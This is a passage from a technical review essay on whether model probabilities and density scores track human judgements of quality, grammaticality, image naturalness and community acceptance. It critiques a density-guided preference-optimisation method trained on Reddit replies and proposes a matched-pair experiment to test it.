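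Fewer than 0.5 per cent of random samples were more probable than the turning point, so someone who draws one sample will rarely see the decline in quality. If the share is 0.5 per cent, the most probable of 100 samples lies beyond the turning point 39 per cent of the time, and the most probable of 1,000 does so 99 per cent of the time. Quality rises with probability over most of the range, but choosing the most probable of many samples often selects one from the part where quality falls. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues tried to exploit the rising part with a sampler that favoured probable text and discarded anything past the turning point. It still did worse than simpler methods that sample token by token.

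*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) suggests, as an explanation, that people expect a text to contain close to the average amount of information for the language. A text's information is its negative log probability, and the average is the language's entropy. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. The idea resembles the typical set, although the formal definition of that set does not fit ordinary language models.

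One study tested whether people prefer texts whose information content is close to the model's entropy. Five annotators rated each text in a set of stories and news summaries written by people and by models. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had higher average ratings than those outside that range, and the stories ranked last were mostly too probable. However, the right amount of information is at best a necessary condition for acceptability, since a dangerous recipe can be exactly as surprising as a safe one.

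These experiments used systems that are now several years old, and endless loops are not typical of current language models. A more recent analysis gives a reason why probability and quality would differ even for a perfect model.

### Grammar and the probability of a message

Grammaticality is a simpler judgement than quality, and linguists have long argued that it differs from probability. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was extremely improbable when he made it up in the 1950s, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical.

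Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, divide the probability of a string into two parts. A speaker first has a message m, with probability P(m), and then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. In their simplified model, the chance of each error is ε and there are K possible errors to make. If s is the correct sentence and s′ contains one error, then approximately

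log P(s) = log P(m) + log(1 − ε)

log P(s′) = log P(m) + log(1 − ε) − log(K/ε).

With ε = 0.01 and K = 100, the error lowers the log-probability by 9.2 nats. A message that is a million times as common as another has an advantage of 13.8 nats, so its ungrammatical version is more probable than the grammatical version of the rare message. GPT-2, for example, assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

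No probability threshold can therefore separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even for a model that describes the world correctly, because such a model should give rare messages low probability. Subtracting log P(s′) from log P(s) solves the problem when both strings express the same message m, because P(m) cancels and only log(K/ε) remains. Linguists call two such strings a minimal pair.

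Correcting for length and word frequency is a weaker remedy. A common correction takes the sentence's log probability, subtracts the log probability its words would have if drawn independently at their usual frequencies, and divides by the number of words. This helps with a sentence that contains a rare name. But "The man ate the fish" and "The fish ate the man" are both grammatical, and the first message is much more common. The correction can't remove the resulting difference in probability, because the two sentences have the same words and the same length.

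Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and the results supported its three predictions:

- The log probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair rise and fall together, because they share a message.
- Within a pair, the difference in log probability correlates with the difference in people's acceptability ratings.
- Without pairing, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap heavily.

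Critics object that people can judge a single sentence without a comparison, so a model that needs one must differ from people. Hu and colleagues reply that a string's probability reflects both grammatical knowledge and knowledge of what people tend to say, and that researchers compare a pair of sentences to separate the two.

### Matched pairs of images

The strongest evidence that learned densities can follow human judgement comes from the same kind of comparison with images. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 16 image generators and 9 video generators, all openly available.

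Fukiage used each model's prediction loss instead of an exact density. To measure it, Fukiage added random noise to an image, had the model predict that noise, and averaged the error over 50 or 100 noise levels and 20 draws of noise. A low loss roughly corresponds to a high likelihood.

The experiment had two sets of image pairs, each with an original and an altered version:

- **Faces.** The alteration flipped the eyes and mouth of 140 faces upside down. In an upright face this looks grotesque, but people hardly notice it when the whole picture is upside down, which psychologists call the Thatcher effect. Each face appeared both ways up, for a total of 280 pairs.
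- **Lit scenes.** In 288 pairs of computer-generated scenes, the alteration swapped the shadows or reflections of two objects, or mirrored one object so that its shading no longer matched the light.

These alterations rearrange parts of the image without adding or deleting objects, so colours and edges stay nearly the same. People viewed the images one at a time and rated each on a five-point scale from very unnatural to natural. After Fukiage excluded inconsistent raters, each face had about 36 ratings on average and each scene about 26.

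The table gives correlations between loss and rated unnaturalness, so a positive figure means agreement.

| Comparison | Faces | Lit scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each original image, median model | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| Loss of each altered image, median model | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| Difference within each pair, median model | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Difference within each pair, best model | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The loss of a single image was almost useless for predicting people's judgements, but the difference in loss between two versions of the same image agreed with those judgements for all 25 models. The best models also agreed with people about which swapped shadows looked wrong. Shadows swapped between two orientations of a teapot looked wrong to people and raised these models' loss. People rarely noticed the swap when the shadows came from a torus knot, a tangled ring with no obvious front, and the loss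 changed little.

Training on human preferences cannot be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained without explicit preference optimisation, reached 0.825 on faces. A model trained only on ImageNet reached 0.577.

Fukiage also measured how far apart the two images in each pair were in the embedding spaces of 12 encoders, choosing the best layer of each encoder after seeing the results. The five best encoders had a median correlation of 0.66 on faces and 0.49 on scenes, compared with 0.82 and 0.60 for the five best generators. The distance between embeddings measures how much an image changed but not whether it got worse, which puts the encoders at a disadvantage in this comparison.

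Much of the 0.84 correlation for faces reflects the large difference between upright and upside-down faces, which both people and models showed. After Fukiage subtracted the average for each orientation, the highest correlation fell to 0.53 for faces, but only to 0.62 for scenes. The raters also knew which kinds of alteration to look for, because the instructions described them, so their ratings measure how visible a known kind of error was more than how natural the image would seem to someone who had no warning.

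### Why matching helps

An image's loss can be treated as the sum of two parts, one that depends on its content, such as a busy background or curly hair, and one that depends on its errors. If the content part varies ten times as much between images as the error part, and the two are unrelated, the total loss correlates with the error part at only about 0.1. Subtracting the loss of the original image removes the content part. Fukiage also used the same random noise for both images so that chance differences in noise would not obscure the result.

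Matching also reduces the dependence on coordinates, although it does not remove it. Under an invertible map f, the ratio of the densities at two points x and x′ becomes

p_new(f(x)) / p_new(f(x′)) = [p(x) / p(x′)] × |det J_f(x′)| / |det J_f(x)|.

If the points are close together and the map stretches space smoothly, the two determinants are nearly equal and the ratio hardly changes. For two unrelated images, the determinants can be very different.

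Subtraction fails when the alteration makes the image simpler or more complex. In a separate test on standard image distortions, Fukiage compared each damaged image with its original, using five models that work directly on pixels. When noise was added, the loss rose with people's ratings of the damage. For blur, compression or reduced contrast, the correlation reversed. Deleting a shadow made a scene physically impossible but lowered the loss, because the image became simpler. Subtraction therefore requires the two images to match in complexity as well as content.

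Models and people differed even on well-matched pairs. A slight change in the colour of a reflection looked clearly wrong to people but raised the loss only a little. Larger models were more sensitive to altered reflections in general, but their losses matched people's ratings no better.

The judgement in these experiments was also unusually close to what a density measures, because an image looks natural if it resembles what people normally see, and the generators learned from large collections of such images. Whether a reply is acceptable depends on more than its resemblance to other replies. On the cooking forum, a matched pair might give the same advice on roasting chicken with two different temperatures, one safe and one dangerous. A language model trained on sound recipes might well assign the safe temperature a higher probability, but it would do so because that temperature is more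 common. On a forum where a dangerous temperature had become popular, the order could reverse.

Two answers to the same forum question usually differ in length, wording and advice, so the difference between their scores still includes most of the variation in content that Fukiage controlled.

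## Using the density of accepted posts to train a language model

Density-Guided Response Optimization (DGRO), which Gerard and Volkova proposed in March 2026, uses the density of a community's past replies to determine which of two answers a language model is trained to prefer.

### From past replies to training pairs

The method has six steps:

1. Collect a community's posts and the replies it accepted, and embed both with a sentence encoder.
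2. For a new post, find the 150 past posts with the closest embeddings.
3. Fit a kernel density estimate to the replies to those 150 posts, using a Gaussian kernel and the median heuristic for the bandwidth.
4. Score each candidate reply by its log density.
5. Label a higher-scoring candidate "preferred" and a lower-scoring one "dispreferred".
6. Train a language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

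The density is local because it changes with each post. On the cooking forum, the score of a reply about resting dough would depend on its similarity to other replies about dough, not on grilling advice.

With a median bandwidth, a kernel estimate ranks points much as distance from their mean does, so the score roughly measures how close a reply is to the average reply to similar posts. The default encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces vectors of length 1, so the inner product of two vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score then ranks replies approximately by their average cosine similarity to the neighbouring replies.

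Suppose neighbouring replies have an average cosine similarity of 0.3, which makes the squared bandwidth about 1.4. If one candidate has an average similarity of 0.35 to the neighbours and another has 0.25, their log densities differ by (0.35 − 0.25) / 1.4, or about 0.07 nats, so the first candidate's density is only about 7 per cent higher.

DPO ignores the size of that gap. For a post x with preferred reply y⁺ and dispreferred reply y⁻, it minimises

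−log σ( β [log π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from before training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training therefore raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the dispreferred one, compared with the original model. The density enters only through the labels, so a pair separated by 0.07 nats counts as much as one separated by 20.

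### The test on seven Reddit communities

Gerard and Volkova first checked whether density agrees with votes. They used a Stanford dataset of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, with both comments in a pair replying to the same post. The preferred comment is the one with more votes, but it must also have been posted later, because earlier comments collect votes by being visible for longer.

They embedded all the replies in the training portion without using the votes. They counted how often the preferred reply in a new pair had the higher density. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For comparison, they fitted one global density to 1,000 random replies from each community and ran a reward model trained on the votes.

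| Community | Global density | Local density | Supervised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |

Averaged over the seven communities, local density was right 64 per cent of the time and the reward model 72 per cent. Density achieved nearly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing without using any labels. In r/askculinary, the community most like the cooking forum, it achieved less than a third. Accuracies with two other encoders were within two percentage points of those with the default.

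Some of the figures are less certain than the reported margins suggest. For r/asksocialscience, the margin is 1 percentage point, but the community has only 188 test pairs, so the standard error would be about 3.5 points even if the pairs were independent.

Gerard and Volkova also report a nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the 150 most similar posts and predicts the majority preference label among them. It scored between 49 and 58 per cent, and they conclude that finding similar examples is not enough without modelling their distribution. But the label in this dataset only records whether comment A or comment B won, and Stanford assigned the letters at random. If the baseline used these labels unchanged, it could do no better than chance. A fairer baseline would rank replies by their similarity to the average neighbouring reply, which might predict preferences as well as the density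 does.

The small amount of data the method needs also suggests that it relies mostly on the average. In r/askhr, 50 training pairs were enough to reach 95 per cent of peak accuracy. These pairs contain at most 100 replies, which is far too few to estimate density accurately in 768 dimensions but enough for a rough average. However, 95 per cent of peak accuracy is a lenient threshold. In r/askbaking, peak accuracy is 60 per cent, so guessing, which is 50 per cent accurate, already reaches 83 per cent of the peak.

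### Common replies or accepted replies

The reference pool in this test contained both preferred and non-preferred replies, so a high density meant that similar replies were common in that context, whether or not members preferred them.

Stanford kept only comments with a score of at least 2, which means more upvotes than downvotes. Every reply in the pool, including the non-preferred ones, could therefore be considered accepted in a weak sense. By that standard, the test contained no rejected replies. It measured whether the more typical of two welcome replies got more votes. A filter for the cooking forum has to recognise replies that moderators delete, such as "Just google it".

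The votes are also an imperfect standard. Reddit displays scores publicly, and Stanford warns that a high score attracts more upvotes. Stanford also says that the preferred reply is not necessarily more factual, and that the dataset is unsuitable for teaching a model to avoid harm.

An accuracy of 64 per cent is still informative. Typical replies tended to get more votes, and in six of the seven communities even a single global density did better than guessing. It remains uncertain which property of typical replies made them popular.

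### Does rising accuracy rule out a bias?

Gerard and Volkova found that density was more accurate when the vote was more lopsided. They grouped pairs by the ratio of the two scores and compared it with accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.48 across all communities combined, and ranged from 0.26 in r/asksocialscience to 0.90 in r/asksciencefiction. Four of the seven communities had significant correlations according to the listed p-values, although the number given in the caption is five.

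They argue that this pattern is inconsistent with a fixed bias in the estimator, because accuracy would not vary predictably with agreement if density merely favoured certain replies regardless of context.

That is true only of a bias towards something unrelated to votes. Suppose a scorer always picks the longer reply, and the difference in length between two replies has a correlation of 0.3 with the difference in their appeal to voters. If both differences are Gaussian, the scorer's accuracy is as follows:

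| Difference in appeal, in standard deviations | How often the longer reply wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 83% |

The scorer is right about 60 per cent of the time overall, which is within the range that local density achieved. Its accuracy rises steadily with agreement, even though it uses no information about any community's norms. The same pattern would occur with any feature that tends to accompany popular replies, such as politeness, correct spelling or relevance to the question.

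Stanford had already pointed out that strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones, and recommended plotting accuracy against the score ratio for any preference model. The upward slope shows that density is related to votes, as the accuracies already had, but it doesn't show why. One check would be to plot the same curve for global density, which ignores context by design. If that curve also rises, the argument fails on the data used to support it.

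### Length and relevance

Length is a plausible hidden feature because it can strongly affect embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With embeddings from the language encoder DeBERTa, the average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, although the authors and topics stayed the same. With BGE, an encoder trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612.

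With all-mpnet-base-v2, the default encoder for DGRO, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and did not rise steadily. That makes length a less likely explanation here but does not rule it out, because Liu and Shu compared random comments, whereas DGRO compares replies to similar posts. A two-word reply to a question about dough might contain too little about dough to lie near the other answers, even if length has no general effect on the encoder.

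Relevance is a more likely explanation. Liu and Shu also compared a reply's similarity to the comment it answered with its similarity to another comment from the same thread, of similar length and by someone with the same political leaning. With all-mpnet-base-v2, cosine similarity was 0.23 higher for the comment it answered, so the encoder places replies near what they respond to. Since similar questions attract replies on similar subjects, a reply close to the local average is likely to be on topic.

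This would explain why the local density beat the global one in every community. On r/asksciencefiction, the global density did no better than guessing. A reply's closeness to the average of all replies there is a poor indicator of whether it addresses a particular question, and its closeness to replies about the same film is a much better one.

Voters do prefer relevant replies, so a score based on relevance is useful. But measuring relevance would not require a density or any record of what the community accepts. The cosine similarity between the reply and the question might be enough. A relevance score would also miss the differences in norms between communities that motivated the method.

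### Results for trained models

Gerard and Volkova trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on pairs of replies that they had labelled using the density. They tested whether the model assigned a higher average log probability per token to the reply that voters preferred. It recovered a substantial fraction of the accuracy of a model trained on the actual votes, and four other base models gave results within 0.6 percentage points of Pythia's.

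Expressing these results as a percentage of the vote-trained model's accuracy makes them look better than they are. If the vote-trained model is right 65 per cent of the time, guessing would score 77 per cent on this scale. Averaging over tokens removes the automatic penalty for long replies, but it doesn't remove any preference for long replies that the model may have learned from the density-based labels.

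DGRO was mainly applied to four communities without preference labels. Three were eating-disorder support communities, on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums. The fourth documented an ongoing conflict on VKontakte, a Russian-language social network. Three language models judged the replies on relevance and on authenticity, meaning consistency with the community's tone and style. They compared DGRO with an ordinary instruction-following model, the same kind of model with examples from the community in its prompt, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the community's text.

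| Community | Wins against the ordinary model | Wins against prompting with examples | Wins against supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict, VKontakte | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is the most informative because both methods learn from the community's own text. The gains over fine-tuning were small, and one is uncertain. For the Reddit community, the paper's text reports 58.8 per cent with a p-value below 0.001, but its table reports 53.8 per cent with a margin of 3.1 points. The table's figures imply a p-value of about 0.016, so the stated p-value fits only the higher percentage.

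Three experts per community compared 50 examples each to check the language-model judges. The judges agreed with the majority of experts about 78 per cent of the time. Since the experts agreed only moderately with one another, this is reasonable support for using the judges on the same two criteria.

Those criteria measure resemblance to the community, which is close to what a density-based reward measures. But people may prefer a post that resembles the community's posts less. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to compare AI-written answers with real ones from question-and-answer sites. People found the AI answer more human-like in 6.7 per cent of comparisons, but would rather endorse it in 60.4 per cent.

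Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different methods rank real answers to the same question by votes. Text embeddings had an average rank correlation of 0.21, while four language models acting as judges ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. Such judges may therefore track experts' views on authenticity but predict votes poorly, and votes are one of the signals that define acceptance on Reddit.

### The limits that Gerard and Volkova acknowledge

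Gerard and Volkova warn that scores become unreliable far from the reference data. In one example, someone argues that semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, is not necessarily unsafe from a compounding pharmacy, which mixes drugs to order. The real reply was that nobody could guarantee its safety or trace its ingredients. Of two replies generated during training, one came from a supposed pharmacist who asked whether there was a shortage, and the other explained the keto diet. Neither addressed the safety concern, but the method labelled the keto reply as preferred. DPO needs only a ranking, so such a pair enters training unless someone removes it.

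A second limit is that the method reproduces whatever a community accepts, including misinformation and harmful norms. This is especially dangerous in eating-disorder communities, where an accepted reply could encourage someone to eat less. The method cannot correct this itself, so Gerard and Volkova recommend filtering the data or adding separate safeguards.

The density also reflects only the people who shaped the record. It leaves out silent readers and members who left, although a trained model may affect them too. Coordinated voting can change which replies enter the reference set, and a group could post many similar replies itself. If 30 of the 150 neighbouring replies came from such a group, they would make up a fifth of the local average.

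Gerard and Volkova respond that DGRO describes how a community behaves and does not endorse its norms. They consider it unsuitable for aligning models across a whole platform and would limit it to stable communities with established norms, enough data, and values that suit the model's purpose. They say explicit human supervision remains necessary elsewhere.

This is a reasonable defence of density as a research tool. It is weaker once a model trains on the scores, because scores that described what members usually say then shape what the model says to people who ask for help. Even for research, the defence needs evidence that density tracks acceptance, which a test without rejected replies can't provide.

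### Training on votes directly

No independent replication of DGRO seems to have appeared by December 2026, but related methods provide some evidence about community feedback as a training signal. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) built DPO pairs from votes on r/SuicideWatch, a support community. Each pair combined a preferred reply from the top 2 per cent by score with a rejected reply from the bottom 15 per cent, at least 15 points lower. Unlike a density of accepted replies, these pairs record what members liked less.

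Crowd workers gave the vote-trained model's replies an average of 4.36 for empathy and 4.47 for safety, compared with 2.93 and 3.15 for the community's own replies. The raters were not community members, who might have judged differently, but the result suggests that closeness to typical replies is a questionable target in a sensitive setting. Reply length also needs monitoring. The community's replies averaged 215 words, the vote-trained model's 239, and those of a version trained further on the crowd workers' ratings 331.

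In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model to predict Reddit scores and used it to train six small language models. With ordinary chat prompts, the models mostly became better at recognising humour and less toxic, but all six did worse on a test of truthfulness. Giving the reward model the name of the community and the time of posting raised its AUROC for predicting scores from 0.750 to 0.772, but a language model trained with this improved predictor was more toxic than one trained with the original. Accuracy at predicting votes, the main evidence for local density, is therefore not enough to show that a signal is good for training.

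*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) takes another approach, training a model so that the average features of its completions match those of reference texts. For each post, a single reply has the highest density score, so rewarding density could push a model towards stock answers. Matching averages does not reward a reply merely for being in the densest region.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

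A decisive test needs a community with a complete record of submissions, including replies that moderators removed. Each test pair would consist of an accepted and a rejected reply to the same post, with nearly the same word count and nearly the same cosine similarity to the post. This extends the matched pairs from the previous section. Matching on word count alone may not be enough, because *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that changes of topic within a text can cause effects that researchers attribute to length.

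The experiment would then compare several scores on the same pairs:

- **Density of all submissions near the post.** This measures how common a reply is.
- **Density of accepted replies near the post.** If acceptance adds information, this should do better than the density of all submissions.
- **Ratio of accepted density to the density of all submissions.** This estimates relative acceptance rates and removes the advantage of common replies.
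- **Density of accepted replies from another community on the same subject.** If the method learns local norms, a community's own replies should work better than these.

A placebo test modelled on one by Liu and Shu would replace every neighbouring reply with a random reply of the same length. Any accuracy that remained could not come from the content of the neighbouring replies. The researchers should also run the scores on unmatched pairs, with length and similarity to the post as baselines, to measure how much of the original accuracy these two features explain.

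The ratio would work even with the crude median bandwidth. If m_A is the average accepted reply near the post, m_S is the average submitted reply, and both estimates use the same bandwidth h, the log ratio for a reply x is approximately

constant + x · (m_A − m_S) / h².

Taking the difference removes whatever accepted and submitted replies have in common, including their subject, and leaves the direction in which accepted replies differ from submissions in general. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to training by estimating the ratio between the distributions of preferred and unpreferred outputs.

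Estimating the ratio requires enough rejected replies. If moderators accept 95 per cent of submissions, a neighbourhood of 150 contains only seven or eight rejections, and m_A − m_S would be mostly noise. The researchers would then need larger neighbourhoods or a stricter community. They would also need about 780 independent pairs, ideally one per post, to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 55 per cent from guessing at the 5 per cent significance level. Comparing two scores with similar accuracies could require many more pairs.

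Researchers could train one model on each score, then ask community members whether they would accept the replies, without telling them which model wrote which. In a health community, clinicians should separately judge whether the advice is safe.
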